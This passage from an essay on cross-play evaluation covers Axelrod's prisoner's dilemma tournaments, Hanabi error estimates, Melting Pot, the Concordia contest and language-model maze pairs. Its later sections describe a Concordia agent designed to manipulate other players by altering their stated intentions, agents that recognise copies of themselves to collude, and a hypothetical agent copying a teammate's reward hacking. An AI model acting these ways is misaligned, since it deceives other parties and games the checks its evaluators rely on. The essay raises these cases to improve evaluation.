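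Further down, 40 of the 63 entries changed rank, mostly by one to three places. Near the top, an entry called Champion moved the most, falling from second to 12th. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall, because Champion beat the programs now in second and third place in only one of the 25,000 reruns. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug in Champion's surviving code that meant a counter could carry over from one game to the next. They don't know whether the bug affected Axelrod's results, or whether Axelrod used a different version of the program.

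### Pairings that share an agent

The reruns used fixed programs, so only the moves within games could vary. Training adds another source of chance, the random seed, and playing more games doesn't reduce it. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, but training one agent for the two-player game takes them more than 40 hours. Evaluators can therefore measure each pair's score almost exactly, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few trained agents.

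A cross-play matrix can hide how few there are. Ten agents fill 90 cells outside the diagonal, and it is tempting to treat these as 90 separate measurements. But each agent appears in 18 of them, so one unusually good or bad agent shifts all 18 together. Suppose that each agent i adds its own amount aᵢ to the score of any pair it joins:

J(i, j) = m + aᵢ + aⱼ

The average over all the pairs is then m plus twice the average of the a's. Its accuracy depends on the ten values of a, regardless of how many cells they fill. If these values have variance σ² from one training run to the next, the average over S agents has variance 4σ² / S. The usual method estimates this variance by dividing the variance of the cells by the number of cells. With ten agents, this gives a standard error less than a quarter of the true one.

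Forkel and colleagues show that the usual average is still unbiased, but that the standard error reported with it is not. Their remedy is to use each agent in only one pairing. An evaluator who wants n independent results from a two-player game trains 2n agents and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If X₁ to Xₙ are the scores of these pairs, averaged over both seats, then:

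average = (1 / n) × the sum of the Xₖ

standard error = √(the sum of (Xₖ − average)² / (n × (n − 1)))

Ten agents then yield five results instead of 90. If agents differ only in general quality, as in the formula for J(i, j), the average from the five pairings is exactly as precise as the average from the full table. If the scores depend mainly on whether two particular agents share a convention, the full table holds more information, some of which the remedy discards.

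Forkel and colleagues did not use the remedy for their own main Hanabi results, because of the computing it required and because earlier papers had used the ordinary method. They reported a cross-play score of 24.45, with a standard error of 0.02, for four agents trained with the high-entropy method, and judged the lead over Off-Belief Learning, at 24.30, to be statistically significant. But if all the variation came from differences in the agents' general quality, the true standard error with four agents would be about 0.07, and a lead of 0.15 could well be due to chance. The rise from 0.31 to 24.10 in four-player games is far too large to be due to chance.

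Wolski and colleagues applied the remedy within each pair of implementations they compared, but the same seed still met a partner from every other implementation, so the interval around their overall average may be somewhat too narrow. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results. For each of seven pairings between levels of training, it tested all 25 combinations of five seeds on one side with five on the other. This revealed two small asymmetries between partners that a test with one seed per side had missed, but the 25 results for each pairing came from only ten agents.

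### The kingmakers of Axelrod's first tournament

Chance can't explain a reversal in rankings when the results stay the same and only the list of partners changes. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores from Axelrod's first tournament, which contain an example. The 14 entries and the random program were each paired with all 15 programs, including themselves, and two players who always cooperated with each other got 600 points each.

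The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. They scored between 594 and 602 points with one another, so those games barely separated them. Their order depended on the other seven partners, and largely on two that Axelrod called kingmakers, the programs by Downing and Graaskamp. The table below gives the eight programs' scores with these two partners, and their totals with and without those scores.

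| Program | Total with all 15 partners | With Downing | With Graaskamp | Total without these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 7,568 | 597 | 597 | 6,374 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 601 | 310 | 6,596 |
| Nydegger | 7,288 | 158 | 433 | 6,697 |
| Grofman | 7,237 | 309 | 376 | 6,552 |
| Shubik | 7,211 | 271 | 348 | 6,592 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 7,166 | 200 | 319 | 6,647 |
| Friedman | 7,102 | 207 | 307 | 6,588 |
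| Davis | 7,077 | 194 | 307 | 6,576 |

Without the two kingmakers, Downing and Graaskamp, as partners, Tit for Tat drops from first to eighth and Nydegger's program rises from third to first. These rankings come from the published scores with the two kingmakers' columns left out, and no games were replayed. With all 15 partners included, Tit for Tat finishes 280 points ahead of Nydegger. It outscores Nydegger by 439 points with Downing and 164 with Graaskamp, but scores 323 fewer points with the other 13 partners.

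This doesn't make Tit for Tat's win a mistake. It got almost complete cooperation from Downing and Graaskamp, which most other programs handled badly, and that is a strength if future partners resemble those two. Kingmakers are hard to avoid when many partners in the pool are alike, since only the unusual ones can separate the agents. But the published ranking depends on Downing and Graaskamp making up two-fifteenths of the pool, much as the order of agents A and B depended on partner X having more than 4/9 of the weight.

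Scores with a few partners can also predict an entry's average score in a larger field. Axelrod found that scores with just five of the 63 partners in the second tournament explained about 98 per cent of the variance in entries' overall averages. In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, scores with the same five explained 96 per cent.

### A different format and a different measure of success

Rapoport and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, found the winner of each group from the published scores, and sent the three winners to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 ways of assigning the programs to the groups. Tit for Tat reached the final in 42.1 per cent of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0 per cent. The program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30.0 per cent, and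 the one by Stein and Rapoport won 24.8 per cent.

The groups and the final are small partner pools, so they also test how much a program's results depend on its partners. Tit for Tat did well in the groups, which could include the kingmakers, but the finalists were usually all nice. The margins in such finals are tiny. In one that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the published scores add up to 1,795 for Tit for Tat, 1,795 for Nydegger, and 1,796 for Stein and Rapoport. When they matched all eight nice programs with one another, Stein and Rapoport's came first and Tit for Tat tied for last, but by the published scores only five points out of almost 4,800 separate the best from the worst. The 11 per cent figure therefore shows that Tit for Tat had no advantage among cooperative programs, not that it played badly against them.

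Counting wins instead of points has a larger effect. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner, so it has no wins and comes last. The programs by Feld and Joss, which were 11th and 12th on points, each outscored at least ten of their 14 partners. Rapoport and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.10) between the two rankings across all 15 programs. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more partners tended to earn fewer points.

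They conclude that Tit for Tat's success depended on Axelrod's choices of format, measure and payoffs. The criticism is fair when applied to general advice, but counting wins is a poor way to measure success in this game because it favours a program that always defects.

### New entries in the second tournament

Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies from a public software library to the 63 original entries in Axelrod's second tournament. Borufsen's entry did best among the originals, placing 16th out of 272. Researchers had used automated search to train most of the strategies that finished ahead of it.

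They then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received only a few more entries. The 272-strategy tournament had already produced a result for every pair, so they could recalculate the ranking for every possible set of one to four newcomers without playing more games. This gave almost 79 million tournaments.

| Newcomers | Tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by Borufsen's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
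| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

When one newcomer was added to the tournament, Tit for Tat lost the tournament in 32 of the 209 cases, but never to the newcomer. Borufsen's entry won 31 of these, and another original entry won the other. In each case, the newcomer changed the order of Tit for Tat and the winner by how it played with each of them.

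The figures for two and three newcomers are very close to what we would expect if any one of those 32 strategies were enough to stop Tit for Tat from winning. By the same reasoning, its share with four newcomers should be about 51 per cent, but the published figure is 75.4 per cent. Knight and colleagues note the uneven pattern but don't explain it, so we should treat the last row with some caution.

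The make-up of the pool explains why Tit for Tat usually held up against a few newcomers but finished below 16th in the full field. With up to four newcomers, at least 94 per cent of the entries were still Axelrod's originals, whereas 77 per cent of the full field was new. The trained strategies that came top of the full field also depended on their partners. They were among the newcomers in the smaller trials, but newcomers won fewer than 2 per cent of the tournaments with four of them.

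The original field suited Tit for Tat unusually well. Its entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The entries cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, compared with 63 per cent in the field of 272. In a summary of the work, Knight argues that Tit for Tat's wins with newcomers reflect a very specific environment and so don't show that it was strong.

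*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies that Tit for Tat never won in 50,000 repetitions. In Axelrod's tournament, by contrast, luck could keep Tit for Tat out of first place in about 37 per cent of runs.

A small change in the rules can have a similar effect by changing how the partners behave. Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1 per cent chance that each move would be reversed. One accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation between Tit for Tat and a similar partner. Borufsen's entry, which has ways to end such exchanges, came 10th in the rerun, ahead of Tit for Tat.

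### Rankings that hold across random fields

Some strategies do well in almost any field drawn from the library. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Each selection contained between 3 and 195 of them and played four types of tournament: a standard one, one with noise, one in which each game could end after any round, and one with both changes. To compare fields of different sizes, they used a normalised rank:

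normalised rank = number of strategies placed higher / (number of strategies − 1)

Ranks are scaled so that the winner gets 0 and the last strategy gets 1. In standard tournaments, Tit for Tat had a median rank of 0.34, or about 35th place in a field of 101. The best strategy, a trained one called Evolved HMM 5, had a median of 0.007, or first or second place in a field that size. Ten of the best 15 strategies were trained, and none of the 15 had a median above 0.076. These strategies stayed near the top even though both their partners and their rivals changed from one tournament to the next.

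This is good evidence that a ranking can be robust to changes of partner within the library, but it doesn't show how the strategies would rank with partners from outside it. The random selections included only strategies from the library. Glynatsi and Knight point out that researchers had also trained those ten strategies to do well against strategies from that library.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), the published version of the study, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper found no strategy that was best in every type of tournament. Evolved HMM 5 was not among the top 15 when games had both noise and an uncertain end. Another trained strategy, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, was in the top four in all four types. Researchers had trained it for games with noise, and Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that training with noise produces strategies that cope better with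 new conditions.

The two versions of the study also show how much a ranking depends on the conditions it covers. The 2020 version averaged results over every noise level from 0 to 100 per cent, while the 2024 version counted only tournaments with noise of 10 per cent or less. Their lists of the 15 best strategies under noise have no names in common. Above 50 per cent noise, a player's moves are reversed more often than not, so a strategy can do well because it is badly suited to the ordinary game.

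### Entries that collude

If competitors also serve as one another's partners, a team can improve its ranking by supplying part of the pool. This happened in a 2004 tournament held for the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work. The organisers added noise and allowed participants to submit more than one entry. A group from the University of Southampton submitted 60, about a quarter of the field, and Glynatsi and Knight report that the group's entries took the top three places.

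The group explained the method in Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each member of a team opens every game with an agreed sequence of moves, which works as a password. An ordinary member that recognises the team's leader cooperates for the rest of the game while the leader defects. If it doesn't recognise its partner as a teammate, it defects until the end. Noise can corrupt the password, so the group used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even when some of its symbols are wrong.

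A simplified calculation shows why this works so well. Suppose that helpers make up a share h of the leader's partners, that all other games bring 3 points a round, and that the opening moves cost nothing. The leader earns 5 points a round from a helper, while a rival earns at most 1:

leader's average = 5h + 3(1 − h) = 3 + 2h

rival's average = at most h + 3(1 − h) = 3 − 2h

The leader's advantage is therefore at least 4h points a round. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament, only 0.135 points separated the first program from the 15th. Helpers could close that gap if they made up 3.4 per cent of the partners, or about two entries in a field of 63. Rogers and colleagues likewise found that a team could be effective when it made up less than 15 per cent of the population.

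The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), presented the winning strategy as one that beat Tit for Tat. The win is not evidence that the leader played better with strangers. In the group's own experiments, the leader spent a few rounds on the password and then played Tit for Tat with anyone outside the team. The strategy was still a clever answer to the competition's rules, and recognising a teammate through a noisy channel is a useful skill.

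Collusion may also help explain why wins and points were negatively related in 2004. A helper that defects against every outsider usually wins those matches, but both players score very few points.

An evaluator can favour one group of agents even if nobody plans to collude. For example, Off-Belief Learning agents would have an advantage in a pool if they made up most of it, because they score far better with each other than with agents from other methods.

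### Checks for an unstable ranking

An evaluator can test much of this without playing more games, as Knight and colleagues did with their newcomers. The checks require a complete table of results for every agent under test with every partner.

To check a ranking, the evaluator can resample the partners by drawing them at random from the pool, with replacement, until the new pool is as large as the original. Some partners appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the ranking, repeats the process several thousand times and counts how often each pair of agents changes order.

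In Axelrod's first tournament, Tit for Tat finished 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. If we resample the 15 partners, it stays ahead in only about 54 per cent of the draws, because its lead depended on one partner. Tit for Tat scored 287 more points than its rival with Graaskamp but 226 fewer over the other 14 partners, and about 36 per cent of the resampled pools don't include Graaskamp.

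When the agents come from training runs, the evaluator should resample whole agents, with all their results, instead of single cells. Each agent's 18 results are linked, so treating the 90 cells as independent would overstate the precision of the estimate. If the same agent is drawn twice, the evaluator should leave out the cell that pairs it with its own copy, since that is a self-play score. With only four or five agents, even this method gives a rough estimate, and the only way to fix that is to train more agents.

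Leaving out one partner at a time shows which partners the ranking depends on. Tit for Tat keeps first place in 13 of the 15 cases. Nydegger takes first place when Downing is left out, with 7,130 points to Tit for Tat's 6,971. The entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi takes first place when Graaskamp is left out, with 7,197 points to 6,971. The second average that Hu and colleagues reported, which excludes the worst agent, is a simple version of this check. Reporting the result for every omission is better, because the worst agent may not be the one whose removal changes the order.

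This test can miss the influence of a partner with many near-duplicates, because its copies remain in the pool. The evaluator should therefore also leave out whole families, such as all partners from one training method, one research group or one participant. In Lucas and Allen's Hanabi pool, where 92 of the 104 earlier agents build on the same method, removing a single agent would change very little. In the 2004 tournament, removing one helper would have left dozens in place, but removing all the Southampton entries as partners would have shown that the leaders depended on them.

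A small family of partners can affect the rankings more than a large one. In Axelrod's first tournament, leaving out all eight nice partners lowers Tit for Tat only to third, behind the programs by Downing and Graaskamp, and it still leads the other nice programs. Leaving out just Downing and Graaskamp lowers it to eighth. If a small family determines the ranking, the evaluator should find out whether the agent is likely to meet such partners in use, rather than simply remove them.

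Evaluators should report with the ranking how often each close pair changed order and which omissions reversed the order. Many close ranks will be undecided. Huang examined the ten highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair software, and gave each software project equal weight. A lead counted only if it was at least two percentage points and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero. By this rule, 39 of the 45 pairs had no clear winner. After Huang corrected for the greater chance of a lucky result across 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

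All these checks rearrange partners the evaluator already has. Resampling Axelrod's 63 entries could not have produced the trained strategies that later pushed them all out of the top 15. To find out how a ranking changes with new kinds of partners, the evaluator has to build those partners and run the games.

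## Evaluating agents in groups of more than two

In a two-player game, the evaluator only has to choose a partner for the agent being tested. In a larger game, the evaluator must also decide how many seats the agent will fill. With four players, one copy of the agent could join three partners, or three copies could join one partner. The same agent may do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

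### Averaging over every split of the team

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extended ad hoc teamwork to settings where a developer controls several members of a team but not all of them. In the paper's example, lifting a box in a warehouse takes three robots. One or two of them may come from company A and the rest from company B, and neither company controls the mix.

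Let M be the number of players and N the number of seats filled by the agents under test. Ordinary ad hoc teamwork is the case N = 1, and N = M is self-play. To score method A with partners from method B, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues play the same number of games with every split in between:

M-N score of A with B = (1 / (M − 1)) × the sum of J(N agents from A, M − N from B) over N = 1 to M − 1

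Suppose four-player teams get these results:

| Team | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 from A, 3 from B | 6 |
| 2 from A, 2 from B | 9 |
| 3 from A, 1 from B | 15 |

The M-N score is (6 + 9 + 15) / 3 = 10. It excludes teams made up only of A or only of B, for the same reason that the cross-play average excludes the diagonal.

A method that scored 15, 9 and 6 would also average 10, but it would be a much better choice for a company that expects to supply one robot in four, so it helps to report the score for each split as well. The M-N score is the same for A with B as for B with A, because both cover the same three teams. A low score can't show which method is at fault, but comparing A with another method in teams with the same partners can help.

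Testing an agent in one seat can miss a skill it needs only when it fills two. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues show this with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each partner independently chooses 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent fills one seat, its choice doesn't affect the team's chance of winning. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one partner chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both partners choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

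With two seats, the choice does matter. If both agents choose 1 with the same probability p, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1/3 + p), which is at most 4/9. If one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the partner chooses 0, which happens 2/3 of the time. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues trained one set of agents for a single seat and another for a varying number of seats. Over 25 rounds worth 3 points each, both sets scored about 33 points with one seat. With two seats, the agents trained for a single seat scored 22.5, while those trained for a varying number scored 48.9, close to the maximum expected score of 50.

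The results were similar in a chase game and in StarCraft II battles. Agents trained to fill one seat on the team did about as well in a single seat as agents trained to fill varying numbers of seats. When the agents filled more than one seat, those trained for varying numbers did better, and those trained for one seat did worse as they filled more seats.

Changing partners lowered scores less in the largest battle. With VDN, one of the general-purpose methods from the Hanabi comparison, teams of five scored 17.2 in self-play and 10.6 in cross-play with other methods, while teams of ten scored 19.9 and 18.1. Team size may not be the reason, because five soldiers against six is also a more uneven fight than ten against eleven. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues chose tasks in which separately trained teams clashed and dropped several in which they didn't, so the results can't show how common such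 clashes are.

*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in Overcooked with two, three and five players. The agents form a team that works with a group of unfamiliar collaborators, so they must coordinate both within their team and with the other group. Agents trained with the paper's method, N-XPlay, balanced these two kinds of coordination better than agents trained with self-play. Self-play is a weak baseline, however, because it gives agents no practice with unfamiliar partners.

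### Focal and background players in Melting Pot

In all these games, the whole team shares one reward. In most of the games in Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, the players' interests partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) calls the players under test "focal players" and those the evaluator supplies "background players". Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but the agents don't encounter the background players until the test.

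A test is in resident mode if focal players are the majority and in visitor mode if they are the minority. Resident tests usually check whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers. Visitor tests often check whether newcomers can pick up the customs of an established group. For m focal players, the score is:

focal score = (1 / m) × the sum of the focal players' rewards

The score is the average reward of the focal players, and the background players' rewards don't count toward it. If two focal players earn 10 and 6, the score is 8. Leibo and colleagues wanted one measure for every game, and the total reward of all players would be useless in competitive games because it is always zero.

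*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. In one game, 16 players plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many ripe berries as an even mix. In one visitor test, four focal players who prefer red join 12 background players who plant green. The visitors would average 4/3 points a berry in an even mix and only 1 point in an all-green field, but the green field produces three times as many berries, so they should plant green too. A resident test of the same game has 14 focal players and two background players.

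Melting Pot also limits how far focal players can divide up roles in advance. Leibo and colleagues draw each focal player independently from the trained population, so a developer can't guarantee that a group contains one agent of each type. In a single round of the 0-or-1 game, this rule would lower the best chance of winning with two seats from 2/3 back to 4/9. In longer games, the agents can still divide up roles by watching one another.

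### Why a successful visitor can make a bad majority

In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, players earn rewards by eating berries, but the berries grow only if someone keeps the river clean. Players who clean have less time to eat. A simplified version with eight players shows how the number of seats affects the score. Suppose that each cleaner gives up 3 points to add 1 point to every player's reward, including its own, and that all the background players clean.

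| Seats filled by the agent under test | Score if it never cleans | Score if it always cleans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 |

A lone agent that never cleans gets 7 points because the other seven agents clean. A cleaner in the same seat would get 5 points, and so would each of its partners, but partners of the agent that never cleans get only 4. When such agents fill every seat, they all get nothing. An evaluator who ran only the visitor test would choose the agent that never cleans, even though the group does badly once such agents become common.

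Always cleaning can also score badly. Among seven partners that never clean, a lone cleaner gets 1 − 3 = −2 points, while an agent that doesn't clean gets 0. A good agent must adjust to the group. One of the background players in Clean Up does this by cleaning only when others are cleaning.

Some of the trained agents cooperated too little, and others cooperated too readily. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents directly on each test to maximise their own rewards, intending their scores as a rough upper limit. In Clean Up and in a game about sharing an apple orchard, these agents fell short because they played selfishly where they needed to cooperate. In Clean Up, only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random players. But in a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating is risky if others don't, agents trained on the group's reward with two of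 the methods matched their selfish versions in self-play but scored closer to random players with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

Leibo and colleagues added a test in which every player is a copy of the same agent, to find agents that do well only at others' expense. They compare it to asking what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Agents can also score low because they have specialised. In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in self-play and with strangers but badly in this test, because some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

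Evaluators can also measure how the focal players affect the background players. Leibo and colleagues calculated the background players' average reward and how equal their rewards were. Background players generally earned more alongside agents trained on the group's reward, which the focal score would not show.

Melting Pot's ranking of training methods changed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, V-MPO came first on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, an updated A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB gained most from a component that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO already had in 2021. They had also added tests and changed the computing set-up, so the new ranking has several possible causes.

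Melting Pot's average scores can mislead because it rescales each test so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a coin-collecting game, random players did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one of the cooking tests, the random player beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the competent background players' way.

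### How the rest of the group affects a visitor's score

McKee and colleagues had used a similar visitor test in 2021 to study how variety in training affects cross-play. They placed one agent among five from another population in an apple-harvesting game, and among seven in a traffic game. They counted only the visitor's reward. In Overcooked they paired one agent with one partner, and in Capture the Flag two agents from one population played against two from another.

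They first varied the number of maps used in training from 1 to 10,000. In all four games, training on more maps improved performance on new maps, and the difference in results between familiar and new maps nearly disappeared at about 1,000 maps. Cross-play results varied more between games. On new maps in the traffic game, visitors did better when either they or the rest of the group had trained on more maps.

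In the harvesting game, visitors scored highest when they had trained on a single map and joined a group trained on 10,000. They scored lowest when they had trained on many maps and joined a group trained on few. A lone visitor's high score in this game may therefore reflect the group more than the visitor. Apples grow back only if players leave some nearby, so groups trained on more maps may have left more for the visitor to take, though McKee and colleagues don't test this explanation.

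They then varied the number of agents that trained together from one to eight, or up to 16 in Capture the Flag. In every game, agents from larger populations behaved more differently from one another. This variety improved cross-play in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, with the largest gain when the population grew from one agent to two, but it made no significant difference in the harvesting and traffic games. Those two games had the most players, but they also differ from the others in many other ways, so group size may not explain the result.

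### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and another program based on a language model, called the game master, determined what happened next.

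All the agents had to use Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory, calculation and the wording of prompts. The contest therefore compared ways of using one model, and its scores are weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would perform.

The five types of situation were haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and playing social games on a reality show. In each, players could gain by cooperating but also had some reason not to. Teams practised on public versions. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar background players, in both resident and visitor modes. Some background players were stubborn, and others cooperated only under certain conditions. A few scenarios offered no real opportunity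 to cooperate and tested whether agents could avoid being exploited.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline, called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

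The five highest-ranked agents and the baseline then played one another in a final. The table gives their Elo ratings, with ranks in brackets.

| Agent | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

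MegaMind led the first round but came last in the final by Elo rating, behind a baseline that had placed 16th. The agent that had placed fourth won. The top four agents in the first round were nearly tied, since a 24-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53 per cent of the time. MegaMind finished the final 128 points behind the winner, which is a much larger gap. This may be because the finalists played with each other instead of the organisers' background players, but Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings, so it could also be due to chance. Three voting rules agreed with Elo on the top three in the final but put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last.

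Smith and colleagues don't rank the agents within each scenario, so it is only partly clear whether the agents' order held across scenarios. If every set of results had put the agents in the same order, all the voting rules would have returned that order. Instead, the eventual winner placed anywhere from second to 13th in the first round, depending on the rule. The rankings must have varied between scenarios or between repeated runs, and some of this variation is probably due to chance.

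The scenarios varied in difficulty, with average scores close to 0.9 in one and far lower in others. Smith and colleagues estimate that requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. With only five types of situation, the effects of these skills are hard to separate from the effects of the situations. For example, they labelled every situation except haggling as requiring persuasion, so the estimated effect of persuasion is largely a comparison between haggling and the other four.

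Resident mode also gives agents a reason to recognise their own copies, as the colluding entries did in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. One Concordia team built its agent to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another team's agent looked for signs of collusion and switched strategy when it found them. Neither approach helped much in the first round, where the two teams placed 20th and 23rd out of 26.

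### When group members change an agent's conduct

Other players can also change how an agent behaves. Smith and colleagues describe a Concordia entry designed to manipulate other players' reasoning. It selectively repeated and altered what they had said they would do.

Being in a group could also lead an agent to break rules that it follows on its own. For example, a language-model agent that does its tasks properly when alone might see a teammate get a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is marked, which is known as reward hacking. If the agent copies the teammate, the group has changed the agent's conduct as well as its score.

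An evaluator who looks only at scores can easily miss this kind of influence. Successful cheating raises the score, so an agent could seem to improve in a group while its conduct gets worse. Testing the agent alone would also miss the problem, because the agent in this example is honest by itself. The evaluator needs to record how often an agent cheats as well as its score, and compare its conduct in otherwise identical groups with and without a cheater.

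The order of the games can also matter. Evaluators normally treat each result in a cross-play matrix as independent of earlier games, which is reasonable for a program that starts every game afresh. But if a language-model agent remembers earlier games, playing with a cheating partner could affect its results with all later partners. Evaluators can clear the agent's memory between games, or vary the order of partners to measure how much carries over. If the agent will keep its memory in use, only the second approach tests it under the conditions it will face.

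## Pairing language models with each other

Language models can talk to their partners, which changes what a cross-play score measures. Two language models can usually ask each other what a message means, unlike Hanabi agents from two training runs, which can't ask about a hint. Language models also start with more in common, because developers train them on much of the same text. A pair of them may fail because neither model asked a clarifying question.

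Self-play also means something different for language models. Most of the agents described so far had practised with their self-play partners and developed private codes. Two copies of a language model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but usually haven't practised the game together, so their self-play score is closer to that of two very similar strangers.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the agent. A model's behaviour depends on its prompt (the instructions and information it receives) and on any software that keeps its notes or plans its moves. A row in a cross-play matrix therefore stands for a model with a particular prompt and software.

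### A maze with half the map missing

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models, all since overtaken by newer ones, on mazes of six by six cells. Each of two agents gets a text map that hides about half of the cells, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can write to each other in any format, but both must agree to a move before it counts, and they have 50 turns. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. A program then checks the route under many possible coordinate systems, to find the interpretation most favourable to the pair. The score is:

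maze score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the pair's last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps short, it scores 0.75. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it began gets a negative score.

Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with both half-maps. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did clearly worse with the two half-maps. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99, but pairs of the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.38 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. These scores include generous partial credit, since the GPT-4.1-mini pairs solved only 1 per cent of their mazes.

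In one failed game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order. As with the two codes in the cat-or-dog game, neither order is better and the players only need to agree, but here either agent could have settled the order with one sentence.

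Stronger models often worked to establish a shared picture of the maze with their partners. o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, fixing the starting position and asking its partner about the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini explained some of its symbols but proposed no coordinates. Across 53 pairings, pairs that did more of this also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models tend to do both, so this alone doesn't show that a shared picture causes success, but the relationship remained after Davidson and colleagues adjusted for model strength.

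### Same-model and mixed pairs

The mixed pairs included four widely used models from different developers. The rows show which model spoke first.

| First speaker | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

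The usual formulas give an average self-play score of 0.67 and an average cross-play score of 0.74, so the models did slightly better with each other than with their own copies. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for most of the difference. Its copies sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the previous move, and sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't interpret. Without Claude Sonnet 4, the averages are 0.74 for self-play and 0.75 for cross-play. We would expect such similar averages if each pair's score depended on the skill of its individual models and no pair relied on a private code.

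Some pairs did worse than this pattern suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with its own copy, but together they scored 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which spoke first. Davidson and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for model strength and developer, the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower between copies than between different models. Agreement isn't always an advantage, however, since two copies may make the same mistake.

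### Who speaks first

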